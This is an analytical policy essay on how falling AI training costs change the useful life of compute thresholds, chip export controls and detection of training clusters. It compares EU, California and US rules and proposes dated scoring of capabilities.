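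The history of supercomputers is the best single guide to what happens at the frontier. Governments kept some control over the fastest machines for four decades by repeatedly giving up control of slower ones. This was tolerable partly because a country still had to buy or build every fast computer it wanted, whereas anyone with a suitable server can run a copy of a leaked AI model.

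## Scoring AI by date instead of once

If a capability can start out like nuclear technology and end up like software, a score is only useful if it names both a capability and a date. Suppose a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train in December 2026, a figure chosen for illustration. With a yearly software gain of *s*, the number of years until it needs only *X* FLOP is

*t* = ln(10²⁶ ÷ *X*) ÷ ln *s*

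### When the capability crosses each threshold

Three values of *X* are worth testing. Two come from the draft MIRI treaty, which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it above 10²². The third, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, is roughly what 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, can do in a year.

Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes that real training runs reach 40 percent of a chip's rated speed. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so 16 chips produce

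16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

The table below gives the number of years from December 2026 until the capability crosses each threshold.

| Training compute | H100s needed for a year-long run | *s* = 3 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 80 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 × 10²³ FLOP | 16 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

In December 2026, a year-long run would take about 8,000 H100s. If that number falls 10× a year, a single chip could do the job four years later. The 3× and 10× columns differ much more than the 10× and 20× columns because the formula divides by the logarithm of *s*.

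These are the dates when a year-long run could begin, so the finished model would arrive a year later. A group with 16 chips would finish slightly sooner by waiting for better software and then training for a shorter time. If the group can't change its methods during the run, the best length is 1 ÷ ln *s* years, which is about eleven months at 3× and five months at 10×. At 10×, the finished model would then arrive 3.5 years after December 2026 instead of 3.7.

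The same calculation can put dates on the limits of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten judge how well inspectors could find clusters of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100s, but they assess each size at a single point in time. A site with 10,000 chips needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Cooling towers stand out because the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and few American commercial buildings of that size have them. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units.

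A violator willing to train for a year could therefore already reach the example capability with a cluster close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The cluster needed shrinks to 1,000 chips after 1.9 years if the requirement falls 3× per year, or after 0.9 years if it falls 10× per year. It shrinks to 100 chips after 4.0 or 1.9 years, respectively. Finishing in three months would take a larger site, with about 32,000 chips in December 2026.

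Even these sizes assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Dated scores for three kinds of activity

The next table applies the high, medium and low scale to three activities: training at the frontier, training the example capability from scratch, and running a finished model that has that capability. The verifiability scores assume a rule that forbids doing any of these in secret. Scores are for December of the year shown, and the ranges cover values of *s* from 3 to 20.

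| Activity | Score | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training at the frontier | Chokepoint | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| | Verifiability | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training the fixed capability | Chokepoint | Medium to high | Low to medium | Low |
| | Verifiability | Medium | Low to medium | Low |
| Running a finished model | Chokepoint | High | Low to medium | Low |
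| | Verifiability | Low to medium | Low | Low |

The frontier scores stay the same because leading developers keep building larger clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

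*AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites an estimate that data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Those runs would be 100 to 3,000 times larger than the example, and the sites would draw 100 to 500 times as much power as the smallest sites that satellites can reliably find.

The frontier scores for 2031 are less certain than those for 2026 because a second chip supply chain or training spread over many sites could lower them. A competitive Chinese supply chain still seems far off. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

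For the fixed capability, the scores depend on how much hardware a year-long run would take. In December 2028, it would take about 890 H100s if the compute required falls 3× a year, 80 if it falls 10× and 20 if it falls 20×. At the price Magic paid for its 2026 training run, the compute would cost $37 million, $3.3 million or $0.8 million, respectively. A government might notice a purchase of 890 chips, and might find the building, but it would have little chance of noticing a purchase of 20.

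By December 2031, a run would need only 33 H100s for a year even at the slowest of the three rates. At 10×, one chip could finish it in about a month, and at 20×, in less than a day. The scores for 2031 are therefore low whichever rate is right. The disagreement about *s* matters most around 2028, when a fixed capability could still be moderately hard to reach or already be easy, depending on *s*.

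A finished model's scores follow a different path. In the table, one company is assumed to have the capability in December 2026 and to keep the weights to itself. Nobody else can run the model without the company's permission, so the chokepoint score is high, although it measures control over a file rather than chips. Verifiability is already poor because one server could run a stolen copy. It scores above low only because inspectors have just one organisation to watch.

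Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to ten months, so an open-weight model with the same capability would probably appear between April and October 2027. The chokepoint score would drop to low within a day of its release. If every developer kept its weights private, the score would fall more slowly, as other companies became able to train models with the capability. By 2031 so many people could train one that keeping the original weights secret would hardly matter.

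Running models at scale is also getting easier. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6×. The difference comes from newer chips with better memory and faster connections. A snapshot that counts only FLOP would leave out this improvement.

A single row labelled "AI" would combine one score that stays flat, one that declines steadily and one that drops suddenly. In 2031, its chokepoint score would have to range from low to high. An average would fall between low and medium, which is too low for frontier training and too high for the other two. A government that relied on the average might give up export controls that still worked at the frontier, or count on them to contain a capability that anyone could download.

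### What moves the dates most

The table below shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the date when the capability needs only 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 16 H100s for a year. It gives each date as the number of years from December 2026.

| Change | *s* = 10 | *s* = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Starting figure 2.5 times lower | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Starting figure 4 times higher | 3.3 | 6.9 |
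| Same spending buys 1.4× more compute each year | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Smaller runs gain less from new software | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| One extra breakthrough worth 7.2× | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| Automated research raises the rate to 50× from December 2027 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Progress slows as the capability ages | 7.9 | Never |

For the starting figure, *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at between 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, with a default of 5 × 10²⁵. The true figure could be 2.5 times lower or 4 times higher than the default. In the example, errors of that size move the date by about half a year in either direction at a rate of 10× a year, and by about a year at 3× a year.

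That range concerns training runs that have already happened. Until a model has a dangerous capability, nobody knows how much training that capability requires. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by three years at 10× a year and by more than six at 3× a year, so the starting estimate can matter as much as the rate.

The gains that Gundlach and colleagues estimate from new algorithms are about 63 percent smaller, on a logarithmic scale, at 10¹⁶ FLOP than at 10²². Each tenfold drop in compute therefore removes roughly 10 percent of the gains' size at 10²². Reducing the yearly rate to match delays the date by about five months at 10× and eleven months at 3×. The delay is modest because compute in the example falls by less than three orders of magnitude. This extrapolation is rough because most of the gains came from a single change, the move to Transformers.

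**A sudden breakthrough.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry about such jumps because governments may get little warning. If the compute needed ordinarily falls by a factor of *s* each year, a jump of *J* brings every later date forward by ln *J* ÷ ln *s* years, so the dates move most in a schedule that assumes slow progress.

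If AI systems took over much of AI research and raised the rate to 50× a year from December 2027, the date would move from 2.7 years away to 2.0 with an initial rate of 10× a year, and from 5.7 years away to 2.3 with an initial rate of 3×. A slow rate today therefore gives much less protection than it appears to.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes how such an acceleration could sustain itself. Suppose that doubling total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is above 1, progress by AI researchers speeds up further AI research enough for the acceleration to continue. Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

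Ho notes that many of these estimates assume software progress of 3× a year. Using 10× instead would raise *r* several-fold. But the estimates also leave out how much past progress depended on larger training runs, and accounting for that would lower *r*. He leans towards thinking that a compute shortage would prevent a runaway, but gives roughly a 15 percent chance that automated research would produce five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. The example would then fall from 10²⁶ to 10²¹ FLOP and cross all three thresholds within that year.

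**Progress that slows with age.** The price of using a capability falls fastest when the capability is new, and training may follow the same pattern. The table assumes that the logarithm of the yearly gain halves every two years. A yearly gain that starts at 10× falls to 3.2× after two years and 1.8× after four, and the total gain never exceeds about 770×. If the yearly gain starts at 3×, the total never exceeds 24×, so the number of chips needed for the capability never falls to 16.

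This assumption is milder than the slowdown in prices, but prices also reflect competition and subsidies. The evidence on training covers too few years to show whether progress there slows too. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, an earlier forecasting tool, handles this problem by capping total algorithmic progress. The model starts with the historical rate of progress in computer vision and adjusts it for how much faster the most important future systems might improve.

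The dates depend more on the yearly rate than on anything else, especially if the rate can change. Even with a constant rate, Ho's 80 percent interval of 2× to 50× a year puts the date between 9.0 years away (at 2×) and 1.6 years away (at 50×). At 10× a year, a tenfold error in the starting figure moves the date by only one year. Governments should therefore put more effort into measuring how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities falls than into estimating the exact compute behind one model.

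The 2031 scores depend less on the assumptions than the individual dates do. They are low at 3×, 10× and 20×, and remain low if smaller runs gain less from new software. But if the rate started at 3× and then slowed, training the capability in December 2031 would still take about 590 H100s for a year, and both scores for training it would be low to medium.

### Errors this method invites

A formula with dates can make weak evidence look precise. The most obvious mistake is to extrapolate a trend that covers only a few months or a few models.

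*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by direct observation, drawing trend lines through as few as three models. Epoch AI's review lists three central estimates from the study: 6× a year from the main statistical model (which would put the 16-chip date 3.5 years away), 20× from a simpler regression (2.1 years), and 10× from direct observation (2.7 years). Individual results from direct observation ranged from 2× a year, which would put the date nine years away, to 400×, which would put it one year away.

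Comparisons over shorter periods can give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold fall every month compounds to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. At that rate, in just over three years, training the example capability would take a single arithmetic operation. The gap between the two models reflects one developer being more efficient than another, not how fast the whole field was improving.

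Even a real trend over several years can mislead. The price of sequencing a human genome fell tenfold between 2007 and 2010. Someone who extended that trend to 2026 would have been right that sequencing would become cheap, but would have predicted a price of about 50 cents. The actual price is at least €100, hundreds of times higher.

Another mistake is to treat a benchmark score as a level of danger. The formula gives the date when someone can match whatever the researchers measured, usually a score on one exam or an average across several. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. Epoch AI recently gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

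The calculated date is too early if a cheap model matches an older one on an exam but fails at long practical tasks. It is too late if a weaker model can reach the dangerous skill by running for longer, although Barnett notes that this may require a large cluster. The date for a dangerous skill should therefore be based on tests of that skill.

Giving AI a trend while holding the technologies it is compared with fixed is also a mistake. Over five years, this matters little for some of them. At the rates in the previous section, the price of synthetic DNA would roughly halve by 2031 and the output of a uranium centrifuge would at most double, but sequencing would become 10 to 25 times cheaper. A new method, such as a much better benchtop DNA synthesiser, could change the scores for biotechnology faster than any of these trends.

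Rates of price decline should also be compared over similar periods. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) compares the fall in AI prices since 2023 with the fastest declines in several older technologies. In their summary, Roodman and Bye put AI's rate at 18 times that of lithium batteries and 54 times that of electricity. If these are exponential rates, batteries became cheaper by a factor of about 1.15 a year and electricity by about 1.05. The electricity figure is an average over the century up to 1973, while AI's covers a few years when the technology was new. AI's average over a century would almost certainly be lower.

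Inspectors' methods may improve too. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the limit of about 10,000 chips for satellite detection comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may already do better. If the smallest detectable cluster shrinks by a factor of *d* each year, a violation that starts *M* times above the limit stays visible for

ln *M* ÷ ln(*s* ÷ *d*) years

provided that *s* is larger than *d*. A three-month run of the example needs about 32,000 chips in December 2026, so *M* is 3.2. If detection doesn't improve, the run stays visible for 1.1 years at 3× and half a year at 10×. If inspectors halve their limit every year, it stays visible for 2.9 years at 3×, but for only about nine months at 10×.

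## How long compute-based rules can last

How long a compute-based rule works depends on its aim. A government may want to notice frontier projects, keep its lead over a rival country, or deny a dangerous capability to everyone. Rules for all three are based on the same counts of chips and FLOP, but some stop working much sooner than others.

### Noticing frontier projects

The European Union and California both use compute thresholds to decide which AI developers to watch. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the official text as of July 2026. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from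 a scientific panel. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters, the training data and the types of input and output.

The article requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It sets no date for a review and no formula for the new threshold.

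California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must publish a report when they deploy a new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

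The California Department of Technology must report each year on whether to change the law's definitions, with the first report due on 1 January 2027 (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The department can only make recommendations, so the compute threshold stays at 10²⁶ until the Legislature passes a new law. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

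### Too broad and too narrow at once

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year as compute gets cheaper. At the price Magic paid for its 2026 training run, reaching the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $33 million. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, reaching it will cost about $6 million in five years. Many ordinary companies could then cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier.

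Models below the threshold also become more capable. If software progress is 3× a year, a training run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2028 will match one of about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, and if it is 10× a year, the same run will match one of 10²⁷. At the faster rate, a developer could stay below the European limit and still train a model far more capable than one trained today at California's limit.

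Lawmakers can fix one of these problems only by making the other worse. Ansari notes that the training compute of frontier systems has grown about 4× a year. The table below shows how a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would have to change to keep up with the frontier at that rate, or to keep covering the same capability.

| Date | Following the frontier | Fixed capability, 3× a year | Fixed capability, 10× a year |
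| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2026 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| December 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| December 2030 | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²² |

After four years, the two kinds of threshold differ by a factor of at least 20,000. California has chosen to follow the frontier. Any review of its definition must keep it focused on models "at the frontier", and the Legislature accepted in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. The EU's choice is less clear, because its law is about dangerous capabilities but requires the Commission to track the state of the art. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically, which would make it follow the frontier too.

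### Critics of thresholds, and the reply

In 2024, when the EU's compute threshold was new, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that governments were relying on compute even though its relationship to risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Training costs have fallen since then, which strengthens her criticism, at least for rules aimed at a fixed capability.

Gupta and Reddie write that a compute threshold misses harmful systems that need little compute and catches large models that have nothing to do with weapons. They add that companies start to game a measure once it becomes a legal target.

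Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos have examined how a developer could add capability with little new training compute. The developer could, for example, fine-tune or enlarge an existing model, or let a smaller model compute for longer when it answers. California closes part of this loophole by counting the compute behind an earlier model that the developer modifies. But its definition leaves out inference and doesn't mention the compute that went into a teacher model used for distillation.

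Ansari's objection is more basic. The EU threshold requires reliable measurements of training compute, but regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain have all depended on self-reported figures from developers. None of these regulators has an independent technical way to check the figures or detect training runs that a developer has left out.

Defenders of thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, reply that the number is only a first filter. Regulators use it to decide whose models to examine, and the examination then determines what the developer has to do. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. California's review criteria also favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply in advance, and that outsiders can verify.

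This reply is convincing if the aim is to notice frontier projects, because a filter can miss some small, dangerous models and still find the large ones. False reports are a weakness, but a company would struggle to hide a frontier project entirely while buying hundreds of thousands of chips. Such a threshold should work as long as the most capable models need the most compute and someone keeps raising the number. That probably means into the 2030s.

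### Keeping a lead over a rival

The newest American rule aims instead to keep Chinese developers behind. Companies in China had been getting around export controls by renting advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

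Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The licence requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American buyers in these countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

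Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) as the level at which the volume becomes significant. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and roughly 760 H100s reach that level.

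If those chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed for a year, they would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre that doesn't need a licence under this part of the rule can therefore supply almost enough computing power to train a model at the EU threshold. A frontier developer needs hundreds of times as many chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing one network among several buildings. A customer might still rent from several unconnected providers.

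The rule already seems to have had an effect. The Business Times reported that within about a week, data centre operators in Asia were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand.

Moonshot forecast that without overseas computing, the time between its major releases would at least double from six months. This could reflect either a lasting chokepoint or a single delay. Suppose the company is five months behind the frontier and each release brings the same improvement as before. If its releases stay a year apart, it advances at half its old speed and falls six months further behind every year, so it would be 11 months behind after one year and 17 after two. But if it loses six months once and then returns to its old pace using Chinese chips or better software, it stays 11 months behind.

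The first outcome is plausible as long as Moonshot can't increase its computing power. In the model Fogelson and colleagues use, a developer on a constant budget keeps improving as hardware and algorithms get better, but more slowly than the frontier. Moonshot would therefore eventually reach every capability the leaders have today.

The forecast is weak evidence, however, because it comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the bureau has promised to consider licence applications case by case. Chinese developers can also keep improving their algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow this work, because rival states already have enough hardware for the experiments.

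In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that stopping the unauthorised distillation of American models would also "slow, not stop" Chinese developers. Fedasiuk points out that DeepSeek's R1 was efficient mainly because of a change in reinforcement learning. Fedasiuk also thinks a ban on distillation itself would be unenforceable, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

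Chip controls may end for political reasons before technological change makes them ineffective. Gupta and Reddie describe how the US government published a worldwide licensing system for chips and model weights in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would withdraw the system. In December 2025, the government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. They blame these changes on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the controls were meant to prevent, which left officials free to trade off security against commercial interests.

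On balance, the November rule shows that compute is a chokepoint at the frontier today, but a government has to keep tightening its rules to maintain it. Washington restricted chips in 2022, tightened the definition of a restricted chip in 2023 and turned to rented computing in 2026, each time to close a way around the earlier rules. These controls can preserve a US lead as long as China lacks a competitive chip industry and Washington remains willing to accept the downsides.

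### The adaptation buffer

Compute-based rules fail soonest when they aim to deny a capability to everyone. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued that governments should stop treating this as a long-term goal. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

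Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first governments could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. Toner expects the same of attempts to contain a fixed AI capability, and considers chip export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

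The alternative is to use what Toner calls the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's appearance in frontier models and its wide spread. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. If experts foresee a capability *f* months before it appears, and it spreads widely *g* months afterward, defenders have *f* + *g* months to prepare. With three months' warning and the present delay of four to ten months before open-weight models catch up, they have 7 to 13 months.

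Toner disclaims expertise in cybersecurity and biosecurity but gives examples of how governments could use the time. They could defend against computer attacks by training the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, building frontier models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have equivalent models, and planning for recovery. They could defend against biological attacks by screening orders for DNA and other materials, preparing to produce vaccines quickly, storing protective equipment, and improving outbreak detection.

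Much of this takes longer than 13 months. The US government took 13 years to extend its guidance on screening DNA orders to makers of benchtop machines. A software company can distribute a security fix within days, but rebuilding the computer systems of thousands of hospitals and water companies is more like the DNA case. Work on slow defences has to start well before anyone trains the dangerous model.

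The buffer can also be shorter than expected. Toner judged in 2025 that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. In August of that year, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it was about to release, on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model, so on that test there was almost no buffer left. The real danger may have spread more slowly, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it.

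Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities better or by delaying their spread. Toner supports both, including the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for a time. In the earlier example, where a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 16 H100s could reproduce it after 2.7 years if the compute needed falls 10× a year, or after 5.7 years if it falls 3×. If nobody published, stole or distilled a model with that capability, the buffer would last years instead of months.

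Withholding model weights also holds back defenders, since published weights help them as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this trade-off and finds that, under its baseline assumptions, the best policy is a "defender-first window", which gives defenders a head start. That result is fragile, because every policy the paper considers comes out best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions it tests, even within the narrowest range. The analysis is more useful for identifying which factors matter, such as how long each side takes to put a new AI model to use, than for settling the policy.

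The general idea is older than Toner's essay. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They recommended reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports similar preparations on the grounds that other safeguards will sometimes fail.

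Adaptation may still not be enough. Toner is pessimistic about adapting if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together, and warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer in which to adapt. Toner also excludes loss of control over AI systems from the case for adaptation, because societies have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than people. Anyone mainly worried about losing control therefore has a stronger reason to slow the fall in training costs.

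### Whether compute caps would slow new algorithms

Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a limit on compute might also slow the progress that undermines it. Barnett tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the total computation and hardware speed used in the original experiments for each innovation, then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

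About half of the innovations would still have been possible if total computation had been capped at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half would also have been possible if hardware had been capped at eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than any law in force.

The two caps block different kinds of work. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, took negligible computation to test but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. The original Transformer experiments used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight older chips, whose combined speed was about 1 percent of the hardware cap. Those 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would cost about $130 at the price Magic paid in 2026.

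Counting every innovation equally probably makes the caps look more effective than they would have been. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to the Transformer and to a better balance of model size and data, and the Transformer would have fit easily under both caps. Researchers working under a cap would also use their compute more carefully and might look for methods suited to small machines.

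Other limitations of the study point the other way. Barnett counted only successful, published experiments, so discovery took more compute than the study shows. Confirming that a method still works at large scale often takes far more compute than the original experiments. The study also leaves out post-training and everything that closed developers keep secret.

Compute caps may become more effective over time. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5× a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

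### Restricting research

If caps on compute do not affect half of the discoveries, a government that wants to preserve a compute threshold has to consider limiting research too. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that some limits on research would be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally, they would cover only research that increases general capabilities or improves distributed training, and would exempt safe, specialised AI.

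If research restrictions cut the rate from 10× to 2× a year, the example capability would come within reach of 16 H100s after nine years instead of 2.7. Nine years is about as long as the slowest estimates for putting security features into most of the world's AI chips. No other measure aimed at training costs would cause as long a delay.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government might notice if a rival recruited many of them for a secret project. But researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. A government with no secret programme would also have trouble proving that it had none.

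Automated research would make these checks much less useful. AI companies are competing to build models that can do AI research, and inspectors cannot interview a model that a developer is running in secret. The restrictions would therefore work better before such models exist than afterwards.

Restricting algorithmic research would also have serious drawbacks. Better algorithms make medical and scientific AI cheaper along with dangerous AI, so delaying them would postpone the benefits as well as the risks. A ban would also limit what scientists may study and publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Algorithms don't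 depend on a comparable physical material that governments could control.

Restrictions would probably slow large-scale testing and open publication more than discovery. A government can find the few companies able to run an experiment on 1,000 chips, but it can't watch everyone able to spend $130. Slowing testing and publication might still help, because an idea that nobody publishes or tests at scale spreads slowly. But this would achieve much less than halting progress, and a government should not base a permanent compute threshold on it.

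### Keeping the option open

Barnett's practical recommendations are milder than a ban on research. They would let AI development continue while making it possible for governments to restrain it later. Two are for governments to track hardware and keep its supply chain concentrated. The other three are to develop ways of monitoring what chips are doing, follow AI capabilities more closely, and begin diplomacy, above all between the United States and China.

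To track AI capabilities, governments would require developers to report what their models can do, any incidents and how many chips they hold. They would also protect employees who report problems. They could go further and place permanent inspectors in AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. The two countries could begin diplomacy by telling each other where their large data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become.

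Barnett wants small buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips, while the US government's November rule restricts renting by Chinese companies. The two are more consistent than they first appear, because both depend on a provider being able to cut off a customer, whereas nobody can easily recover a chip that has been sold.

Barnett argues for acting early partly because nobody knows where the points of no return are. That is a good reason to adopt cheap measures such as reporting and diplomacy, which will stay useful even if training costs collapse. It is a weaker reason to adopt expensive hardware, which may take more than five years to spread. By then, monitoring large clusters would not contain the capabilities of 2026, though it could still help enforce an agreement about the frontier.

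### Comparing designs

Lawmakers have several ways to design a rule that takes falling costs into account:

| Design | Most useful for | Main weakness | Likely useful life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold that rises with the frontier | Noticing | Misses older capabilities | While the leaders use the most compute |
| Threshold that falls with training costs | Denying | Covers more harmless projects every year | Perhaps one to four years |
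| Trigger based on tested capability | Deciding what a developer must do | Comes after training | While the tests measure the real danger |
| Delayed or restricted access to models | Lengthening the buffer | One leak or open release can end it | Months at present, potentially years |

A falling threshold is useful only briefly because it soon covers runs that use too little hardware for inspectors to find. In the example, a year-long run at the threshold needs only 100 H100s within two to four years. Lowering the threshold further doesn't help much if nobody can detect violations. At the faster rate, it would reach 10²² FLOP after four years, and the rule would then apply to anyone who used one H100 for a year.

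Review dates help every compute-based rule, but how often a rule needs review depends on its aim. A threshold meant to follow the frontier becomes about four times too low in a year, which mostly means extra paperwork for some harmless companies. A threshold meant to cover a fixed capability becomes three to ten times too high in a year, so dangerous models fall below it. If a legislature takes another year to act on the review, that threshold becomes 9 to 100 times too high. Yearly recommendations like California's are adequate for frontier thresholds but far too slow for capability thresholds. Supercomputer limits went out of date in the same way when Congress required six months' notice of changes.

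An automatic formula would be faster. A frontier threshold could be a fixed fraction of the largest training run that any developer has reported. A formula for a threshold that tracks a fixed capability would need a reliable estimate of catch-up progress, which doesn't exist yet. A regulator could produce that estimate by regularly measuring how little compute it takes to match a known older model.

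Capability triggers avoid the problem of conversion because they test for the danger directly. Gupta and Reddie propose live tests of skills relevant to weapons, with tasks that change as models and attackers improve, and would adjust export controls based on the results. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that the acceptable level of capability depends on how well a society could withstand the harm. An open-weight model might be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable once hospitals and power companies have better defences.

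But tests can't warn a government before training, and a regulator has to know that a model exists before it can test it. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. Lawfare objects to licensing that focuses on deployment because some of the most serious risks may come from this internal use. The most sensible arrangement is probably to use a compute threshold to decide who must test their models, then use the results to decide what happens next. EU law already comes close to this, although it also presumes that models above its threshold are dangerous.

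Controls on access to models depend least on the price of compute. They include safeguards against distillation, identity checks on customers, and delays before a developer publishes its weights. Identity checks are the easiest to avoid, because a customer rejected by one provider can split the work among several others. Delaying publication would add the most to the buffer, since open weights currently spread a capability years before small groups could afford to train it.

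US policy has recently moved the other way. The November rule formally removed an export category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster, though that category covered only closed models and the government had never enforced it.

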